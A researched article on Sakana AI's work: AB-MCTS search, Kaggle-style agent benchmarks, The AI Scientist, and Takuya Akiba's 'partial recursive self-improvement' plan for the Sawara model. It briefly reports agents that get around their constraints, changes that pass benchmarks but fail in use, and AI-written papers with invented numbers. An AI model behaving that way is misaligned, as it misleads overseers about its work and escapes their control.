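Any agent of this kind has to divide a limited number of model calls between starting again and improving what it has. In *Wider or Deeper?*, Inoue, Misaki and colleagues (2025) proposed a general method for doing this, called adaptive branching Monte Carlo tree search (AB-MCTS). Akiba started the project, helped design the algorithm and supervised the work.

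The two simplest strategies are repeated sampling and sequential refinement. Repeated sampling means asking the model the same question many times and keeping the best answer, but it never improves a promising one. Sequential refinement keeps revising one answer, which works badly if the first attempt was misguided. Standard Monte Carlo tree search, the family of methods that DeepMind's AlphaGo used to play Go, can do both. Earlier versions for language models fixed in advance how many new answers to generate at each point, often five, while AB-MCTS doesn't limit the number this way.

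It arranges the answers in a tree. First attempts branch off from the question, and each revision branches off from the answer it revises. To add an answer, the algorithm starts at the question and considers its options there, which are a fresh attempt or any of the existing branches. For each option a, it estimates a probability distribution of the score that the next answer would get, and then draws one score at random from each distribution:

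r̃ₐ ~ p(r | a, scores so far)

The algorithm takes the option with the highest draw. If that option is a new attempt at the question, the model writes an answer. If it is an existing branch, the algorithm moves to that branch's answer and chooses again, between a new revision and the existing ones. When it reaches an answer with no revisions, the model revises it. The algorithm then scores the new answer, updates the distributions on the path to it and starts again at the question.

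This way of choosing is called Thompson sampling. The algorithm usually picks an option with good scores, but an option with few scores has a wide distribution and occasionally produces a high draw, so it still gets tried. A fresh attempt has no scores of its own, so one version of AB-MCTS, called M, estimates the attempt's distribution from the scores in all the existing branches. The other version, called A, is simpler to compute and first decides only between making a fresh attempt and continuing with an existing answer.

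This example uses version M and invented numbers. The model has to write a program that passes ten tests, and the score is the share it passes. Two first attempts, A and B, have scored 0.2 and 0.6.

| Call | Draw for fresh attempt | Draw for branch A | Draw for branch B | What happens | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.65 | The model revises B, giving B1 | 0.7 |
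| 4 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.75 | In branch B, B1 draws 0.80 and a new revision of B draws 0.60, so the model revises B1 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 | The model starts again, giving C | 0.9 |

Sequential refinement would have used all its calls to revise A. Repeated sampling might have found C sooner, but it could not have used the next call to fix C's one failed test.

Inoue and colleagues compared the methods using 128 calls per problem. The table shows the percentage of problems that GPT-4o solved on two collections of programming problems and on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few examples. Version A appears twice because the team tried two kinds of probability distribution.

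| Method | LiveCodeBench | CodeContest | ARC-AGI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeated sampling | 37.8 | 37.9 | 15.0 |
| Sequential refinement | 37.8 | 30.1 | 8.7 |
| Standard tree search | 36.7 | 37.5 | 9.0 |
| AB-MCTS, version M | 38.9 | 40.6 | 12.3 |
| AB-MCTS, version A (Gaussian) | 39.1 | 40.2 | 13.0 |
| AB-MCTS, version A (Beta) | 38.7 | 40.4 | 14.0 |

The gains are small, and repeated sampling is still ahead on ARC-AGI. AB-MCTS's consistency is more impressive. It does reasonably well whether fresh attempts or revisions work better on a task, and the user doesn't have to know which in advance. It also makes better use of a large number of model calls. With 512 calls to another model, DeepSeek-V3, it overtook repeated sampling on ARC-AGI, where repeated sampling's scores had almost stopped improving.

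The team then let the algorithm also choose which model to call. Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* (2025) describes a test on 120 tasks from ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the puzzles, with up to 250 calls per task. With o4-mini alone, repeated sampling found a correct program for 23 percent of the tasks and AB-MCTS found one for 27.5 percent, a difference of about five tasks. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 raised the figure above 30 percent. In one case, o4-mini wrote an incorrect program and the other two models used it to find a correct one.

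These percentages count a task as solved if any of the 250 programs was correct. The usual rules allow two final answers, and using a simple method to select two programs from the search lowered the success rate to 19.2 percent. The search could score programs only on the puzzle's examples, which a program can fit without implementing the right rule.

### Can AI solve Kaggle?

Kaggle is a website for data science contests, in which entrants train models to make predictions about hidden data, often over about three months. Akiba has held the site's top rank, Grandmaster, since 2019. His August 2025 talk was mostly about MLE-Bench, a test OpenAI released in October 2024. *MLE-Bench* uses 75 finished Kaggle contests and measures how often an agent's result would have earned a medal. In a contest with 1,000 or more teams, the top 10 percent get at least a bronze medal, but only about a dozen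 teams get gold.

The best agent at the launch, AIDE running OpenAI's o1-preview, reached medal level in 16.9 percent of the contests. Akiba explained that AIDE usually tries to improve its highest-scoring program so far, but sometimes tries to repair one that crashed. It also gives the model summaries of its earlier attempts. A newer agent, ML-Master, uses a tree search and inserts such summaries into the model's chain of reasoning, whereas other agents put them in the instructions.

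ML-Master had reached gold level in 17.3 percent of the contests. Akiba warned that this was probably not its chance of winning gold in a contest held at the time. One reason is that the contests are old, so models may have read the winners' explanations during training, and the human entrants worked without today's tools.

Akiba ended with a guess about when AI would solve Kaggle. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had found that the length of software tasks that models can complete with 50% success, measured by how long they take a person, was doubling about every seven months. Akiba extrapolated "very crudely" to three-month tasks and got a date of around 2028 to 2030. He followed it with a string of question marks and a reminder that Kaggle is not quite the same as software work. One way to get that range is to start from one-hour tasks in early 2025. Three months of full-time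 work is about 500 hours, which is about nine doublings from one hour. That takes until mid-2030 if each doubling takes seven months, or early 2028 if each takes four.

Scores on OpenAI's *MLE-Bench* have risen quickly since then. In February 2026, an agent called Disarray, which combines four models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, reached medal level in 77.8 percent of the contests on the leaderboard, with 24 hours for each. Another agent, LoongFlow, reached 62.7 percent with Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller and cheaper model. Both figures are more than three times the 16.9 percent at the benchmark's launch. They include bronze and silver medals, so they can't be compared directly with ML-Master's 17.3 percent, which counts only gold medals.

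Progress has been less even in specialised fields. In *ReX-MLE*, Kenia, Zhang and Rajpurkar (2026) tested AIDE, ML-Master and a third agent on medical imaging contests. Most of their entries ranked in the 0th percentile, below practically all the human experts, because the agents lacked knowledge of the field and made engineering mistakes. The models included GPT-5, which is now more than a year old, so current models may do better. Akiba's forecast is still open, since it was about live contests and its earliest date is 2028.

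### What a contest leaves out

Contestants start with a clear problem, a scoring program and a deadline, whereas researchers often have to find the problem themselves and work out how to tell whether they have solved it. ALE-Agent's win at AHC058 is good evidence that an agent can discover a method its examiners had not thought of, but the agent could test every idea against a score within minutes. Inoue and colleagues list the need for a reliable score as a limitation of AB-MCTS, and the drop from 30 to 19.2 percent on ARC-AGI-2 gives an idea of how much results can suffer when the score is incomplete.

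In the August 2025 talk, Imajuku cautioned that good contest results do not directly translate to industry, even for practical uses close to the contests, and said that creating suitable problems could be a research topic in itself. Imajuku also advised people building agents to work with domain experts, who notice things that developers miss, and to let agents use experience from one contest in the next. At that time, ALE-Agent needed far more attempts than a person to find a good improvement.

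Akiba has used this division of labour as a contestant. When Akiba's team won the ICFP contest again in 2025, it wrote a solution by hand and then gave the code to ShinkaEvolve, Sakana AI's evolutionary program for improving code. Akiba reported that ShinkaEvolve significantly improved the solution's performance.

Some AI research already resembles these contests, because a training method or a merging recipe can be scored. Someone still has to choose the score well. The search for EvoLLM-JP, for example, required the reasoning to be in Japanese. Without that rule, it could have given a high score to a model that solved the problems in English.

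## Automated AI research and Akiba's argument about partial self-improvement

ALE-Agent worked on problems that people had set, but The AI Scientist, which other researchers at Sakana AI built with several universities, picks its own. It prompts a language model for research ideas and discards those too close to published work. It then writes and runs the experiments and turns the results into a paper, which an AI reviewer grades. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Scientist*, put the cost at under $15 a paper. Their version needed starting code for each topic. Yamada, Lange and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Scientist-v2*, removed that requirement and added a tree search over experiments.

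With the organisers' consent, the team submitted three of its papers to a workshop at ICLR 2025. One, about a training technique that had not worked, received an average score of 6.33 from human reviewers, which was enough for acceptance, and the team withdrew it as planned. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu et al., 2026), which *Nature* published in March, reports that people picked the most promising outputs at each stage but did not edit them. It adds that the workshop accepted 70 percent of submissions and that the team thought none of the three papers was good enough for the main conference.

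An outside test of the 2024 version went badly. Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025), in *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, gave it a small project on recommendation software. It rated all 12 ideas as novel, including well-known techniques and two ideas that the testers had supplied. Five of the 12 experiments failed because of coding errors, and four of the seven finished papers contained wrong or invented numbers. Still, each paper cost about $6 and took about 3.5 hours of human work, which Beel and colleagues called remarkable. They ran the system with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the failure rates are weak evidence about current systems.

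Akiba did not co-author the 2024, 2025 or 2026 paper. When Akiba said in October 2026 that "we published the AI Scientist in 2024", "we" meant the company.

### The October 2026 talk

Akiba made that remark in a talk at the Tokyo symposium on October 26 about why Sakana AI now wants to build its own language models. In earlier projects there, such as ALE-Agent and AB-MCTS, Akiba mostly looked for interesting ways to use strong models from other companies. Akiba now finds the models themselves attractive to work on again because open models have come close to the best closed ones, and data, training recipes and software are easier to get. A company can also train a model further on its own tools and tasks, and the result sometimes beats a general model.

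Sakana AI had already released Namazu in 2026. It made Namazu by post-training a foreign open model for Japanese users, to reduce geopolitical bias and improve the model's knowledge of Japanese culture. The company will train Sawara itself from pre-training onwards, and is designing it from the start for agent work such as using tools, coding and long tasks.

Akiba had little to report about Sawara itself and spent the rest of the talk on strategy. In the edited transcript that Sakana AI published in Japanese and English, the argument has four steps:

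1. Most of the computing power in language model development goes to experiments, not to the final training run.
2. Progress is computing power multiplied by research efficiency, which is how much a team learns from each experiment.
3. A team's research ability now depends on the density of its talent and on using AI on a large scale.
4. If the team's own model does some of that AI work, it helps to build its own next version. Akiba calls this "partial RSI" (部分的なRSI), which the company's English text renders as "fractional RSI".

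The implication is that a small, very good team can compete with much larger ones. Akiba did not say how much larger.

### Where the computing power goes

The first step of Akiba's argument comes from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI development. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, with 9.6 percent going to final training runs. The share was 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. Epoch AI counts only the run that produced a released model as final, not the trial runs before it.

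So the premise holds for the three companies with available data, though some of the remaining money goes to generating synthetic training data and training models that are never released, rather than to trial and error. The figures also measure spending, not computation. GPUs sit idle more often during experiments, so final runs probably make up a larger share of computation than of spending.

Denain and Wu also conclude from the same figures that a company behind the leaders can skip many experiments by reading what the leaders publish or by training on their models' output. This conclusion may matter more to Sakana AI. Catching up would be cheaper, but the company would save money by relying on other people's experiments, not by learning more from its own. The evidence is thin, since MiniMax's higher share fits the idea but Z.ai's does not.

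### A team with a hundredth of the computing power

The second step is almost true by definition. If every experiment uses the same amount of computing power, the total a team learns is the number of experiments multiplied by what it learns from each. It is less clear whether efficiency can vary enough to make up for a large gap in computing power. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Team | Computing power | Research efficiency | Progress |
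| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Large rival | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Small team, equally efficient | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Small team, ten times as efficient | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| The same small team, with AI that triples its efficiency | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Large rival with the same AI | 100 | 3 | 300 |

The small team has to be a hundred times as efficient to match its rival. Akiba's evidence is ten years of personal experience, which showed a "huge difference" between researchers in how much they get out of an experiment. That is plausible for individuals, but a hundredfold difference between whole teams would be extraordinary, especially since the rival can also hire good experimenters.

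But the simple product may exaggerate the rival's lead, because teams that run many experiments at once tend to duplicate work. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) accounts for this by raising research output to a power λ of at most 1. If a similar penalty applied only to computing power, with λ at 0.5, a hundredfold advantage in computing power would count as only tenfold. The small team in the third row would then match the large rival in the first.

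AI does not obviously help the small team catch up, as the last two rows show. Its rivals use AI too, and Tadepalli notes that AI companies already report faster research because of it. Running AI on a large scale also takes computing power, so a rival with a hundred times as much can run far more of it. Akiba said the AI his team uses is probably not its own, which means the team depends on models other developers have chosen to release. However, AI can plausibly reduce the advantage of having more staff, and Akiba said the team values talent density over headcount.

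The gap in spending is large. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, a hundredth of which is $500 million. But MiniMax and Z.ai develop their own models with about 3 and 4 percent of what OpenAI spent on research computing in 2024. If Sawara only needs to be the best model for Japanese users or for Sakana AI's own tools, its small team can also concentrate its few experiments on those uses.

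### Whether small experiments predict large models

A team with few GPUs has to learn from small models, so its efficiency depends on whether the results carry over to large ones. Developers extrapolate using scaling laws, formulas that predict a model's error from its size and amount of training data. Many researchers have found these laws unreliable when fitted to small models.

Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, blame poor tuning. They fitted scaling laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on a model with 268 million. When they tried 4 hyperparameter configurations at each size, they saw no scaling law. With 64 the law was visible but imprecise, and with 256 it was accurate. Small models need this much tuning because good settings are rarer for them. Only 7.9 percent of random configurations came close to the best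 result at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million.

This is good evidence for Akiba's view of research efficiency. Two teams could run the same small models, and only the one that tuned them properly would learn anything. The smallest models train in under an hour on one GPU, and Akiba created Optuna for tasks like searching hundreds of configurations. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extend a scaling law to much larger models, and their largest test model was about 26 times smaller than the one Akiba's team trained at Stability AI in 2023. They also expect experiments on training data to need different techniques, and Akiba considered training data probably the most important part of pre-training.

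Some improvements are also worth more in large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the Transformer to reach an easy error target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. By extending these trends, the researchers estimate that, on a logarithmic scale, 88 percent of the efficiency gains they could account for up to 2023 came from the Transformer and a later correction to the balance between model size and data.

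Gundlach and colleagues conclude that better algorithms have helped developers with more computing power the most. A team that tried the Transformer at only one small size would have underrated it, because its advantage grows with model size. Gundlach and colleagues discovered this growth with Transformers of at most 29 million parameters, by training several sizes and comparing the trends. A small team could have made the same discovery, but a larger one would have gained more from it.

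### Computing power as a limit on automated research

Even if AI provides almost unlimited research labour, a shortage of computing power for experiments might hold progress back. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour can replace computing power, using the elasticity of substitution, σ. Extra labour can make up for missing computing power if σ is above 1, but if σ is below 1, adding labour helps less and less until the shortage stops progress from speeding up.

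They estimated σ from 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, based on how the companies' mix of staff and computing power changed with wages and GPU prices. Using total research computing power, they got 2.58, which would strongly support Akiba's argument. They then counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its best model. Each of these experiments takes more computing power as models grow. With this measure the estimate was −0.10, statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that extra researchers are almost useless without more large experiments.

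Whitfill and Wu do not know which version is right, and their data are not enough to tell. They assumed that every company always spent a third as much on research computing as on training. The later Epoch AI estimate, which Wu co-authored, implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other development work as on final training runs in 2024. An error in the assumed ratio would not affect σ if the true ratio was constant, but both results could be wrong if it changed over the years.

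Their second version also contains a possible reply to the pessimistic result. It counts experiments as

E = x · K_res / K_train

where K_res is computing power for research, K_train is computing power for training, and x is the benefit of learning from smaller runs. If runs a thousandth of the full size predict the outcome, x is 1,000. Whitfill and Wu treat x as fixed. Akiba's research efficiency amounts to a claim that good researchers can raise it, and if AI could keep raising it, the limit would keep moving.

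Tadepalli asks whether AI progress could go on accelerating with no new chips or staff. In his model, two quantities must both exceed 1:

r_E = λη / β and r_C = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

The first concerns efficiency, or how much research AI does per unit of computing power, and the second concerns capability, or the share of research tasks that AI can do. η measures how fast technical progress raises efficiency, and μ measures how fast it shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and σ here measures how easily one research task can replace another. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. Both estimates are uncertain, and acceleration sustained itself in 49 percent of the simulations.

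Neither condition depends on how much computing power a laboratory has, so a small laboratory could in principle meet them as well as a large one, though it would progress more slowly at first. But the model covers only the computing power that runs AI researchers, not the computing power for their experiments, which Akiba says account for most of the total. The 49 percent figure is therefore not evidence against the objection that experiments will be the bottleneck.

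Sakana AI is more confident than this research warrants. *The Next Paradigm of Artificial Intelligence*, the RSI Lab's founding statement from June 2026, described self-improvement as achievable on "modest, sample-efficient compute" and as a way for more countries to build advanced AI. The news site The Decoder covered the launch in *Sakana AI bets AI that improves itself can break the compute arms race*. It called this plausible but saw no proof that self-improving systems can offset the advantage of large data centres.

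### What counts as partial RSI

Akiba said that "the next version of Sawara could be developed with the help of Sawara", and that whether this is recursive self-improvement (RSI) depends on the definition. Partial RSI doesn't require progress to accelerate or people to leave the process.

Automatic tuning counts as self-improvement only if an earlier version of the model contributes. Choosing Sawara's learning rate would count if an earlier Sawara proposed it, but not if Optuna picked it. This distinction may seem arbitrary, since Robert Lange of the company's RSI team told the symposium that many automated research systems are "a bit like hyperparameter tuning on steroids".

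Whether AI-written training code makes the process partial RSI depends on which model writes it. One useful script written by Sawara for its successor would be enough, because Akiba set no minimum, but another company's model could write all the code for Sawara and the process would not qualify. Leading laboratories that use their own models in development already qualify, so Sakana AI would only be joining its rivals. Tadepalli writes that some version of the self-improvement loop operates today.

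The Darwin Gödel Machine, a 2025 system from Akiba's colleagues and the University of British Columbia, is an agent that rewrites its own code. Doing so more than doubled its score on a software engineering test. It falls outside Akiba's definition because changing the agent's code does not produce a new language model, although it sounds more like self-improvement than one script from Sawara does.

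Other speakers at the symposium defined RSI more strictly. Jürgen Schmidhuber, the company's chief scientific advisor, described it as a system that learns to improve the way it learns, then the way it makes that improvement, and so on. Sebastian Risi, who works on world models there, said the system has to get "better at getting better". Sawara could save its engineers hours of coding and still not meet either definition if the next version were no better at improving the one after it.

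Partial RSI could even slow a team down. If an outside model is better at research than Sawara, using Sawara would meet the definition of partial RSI but delay the next version. A fair test would have the team do the same development work with Sawara and with the best available alternative. Sawara's best chance of winning is probably the specialisation Akiba described, since the company can train it on in-house research tools. Akiba also expects full knowledge of the model and its training recipe to allow a wider range of RSI research, an advantage this test would not measure.

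### Plans for Sawara, and safety

Sakana AI is due to start pre-training the first model, Sawara Small, in December 2026. If all goes well, it will release the model's weights in spring 2027, and a larger model, Sawara Large, will follow at an unspecified date. No earlier Sawara model will be available to help pre-train Sawara Small, so Sawara Large may be the first real case of partial RSI in the series. None of the headlines on Sakana AI's posts in the weeks after the symposium report mentioned Sawara.

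Akiba said nothing in the talk about safety, risk or governance, and a limited search of other talks and interviews found no remarks by Akiba on them. Akiba's colleague Lange told the symposium that safety is very important and that the answer is to use AI to develop AI safely, not to stop progress. In its June statement, the company lists failures it has seen in its own systems, such as changes that pass benchmarks but fail in real use and agents that find ways around their constraints, and promises safeguards that others can verify. There is no basis for attributing either position to Akiba. Akiba's only comment in the talk on how the balance between people and AI should change was the hope that Sawara will take on more and more of the development process.
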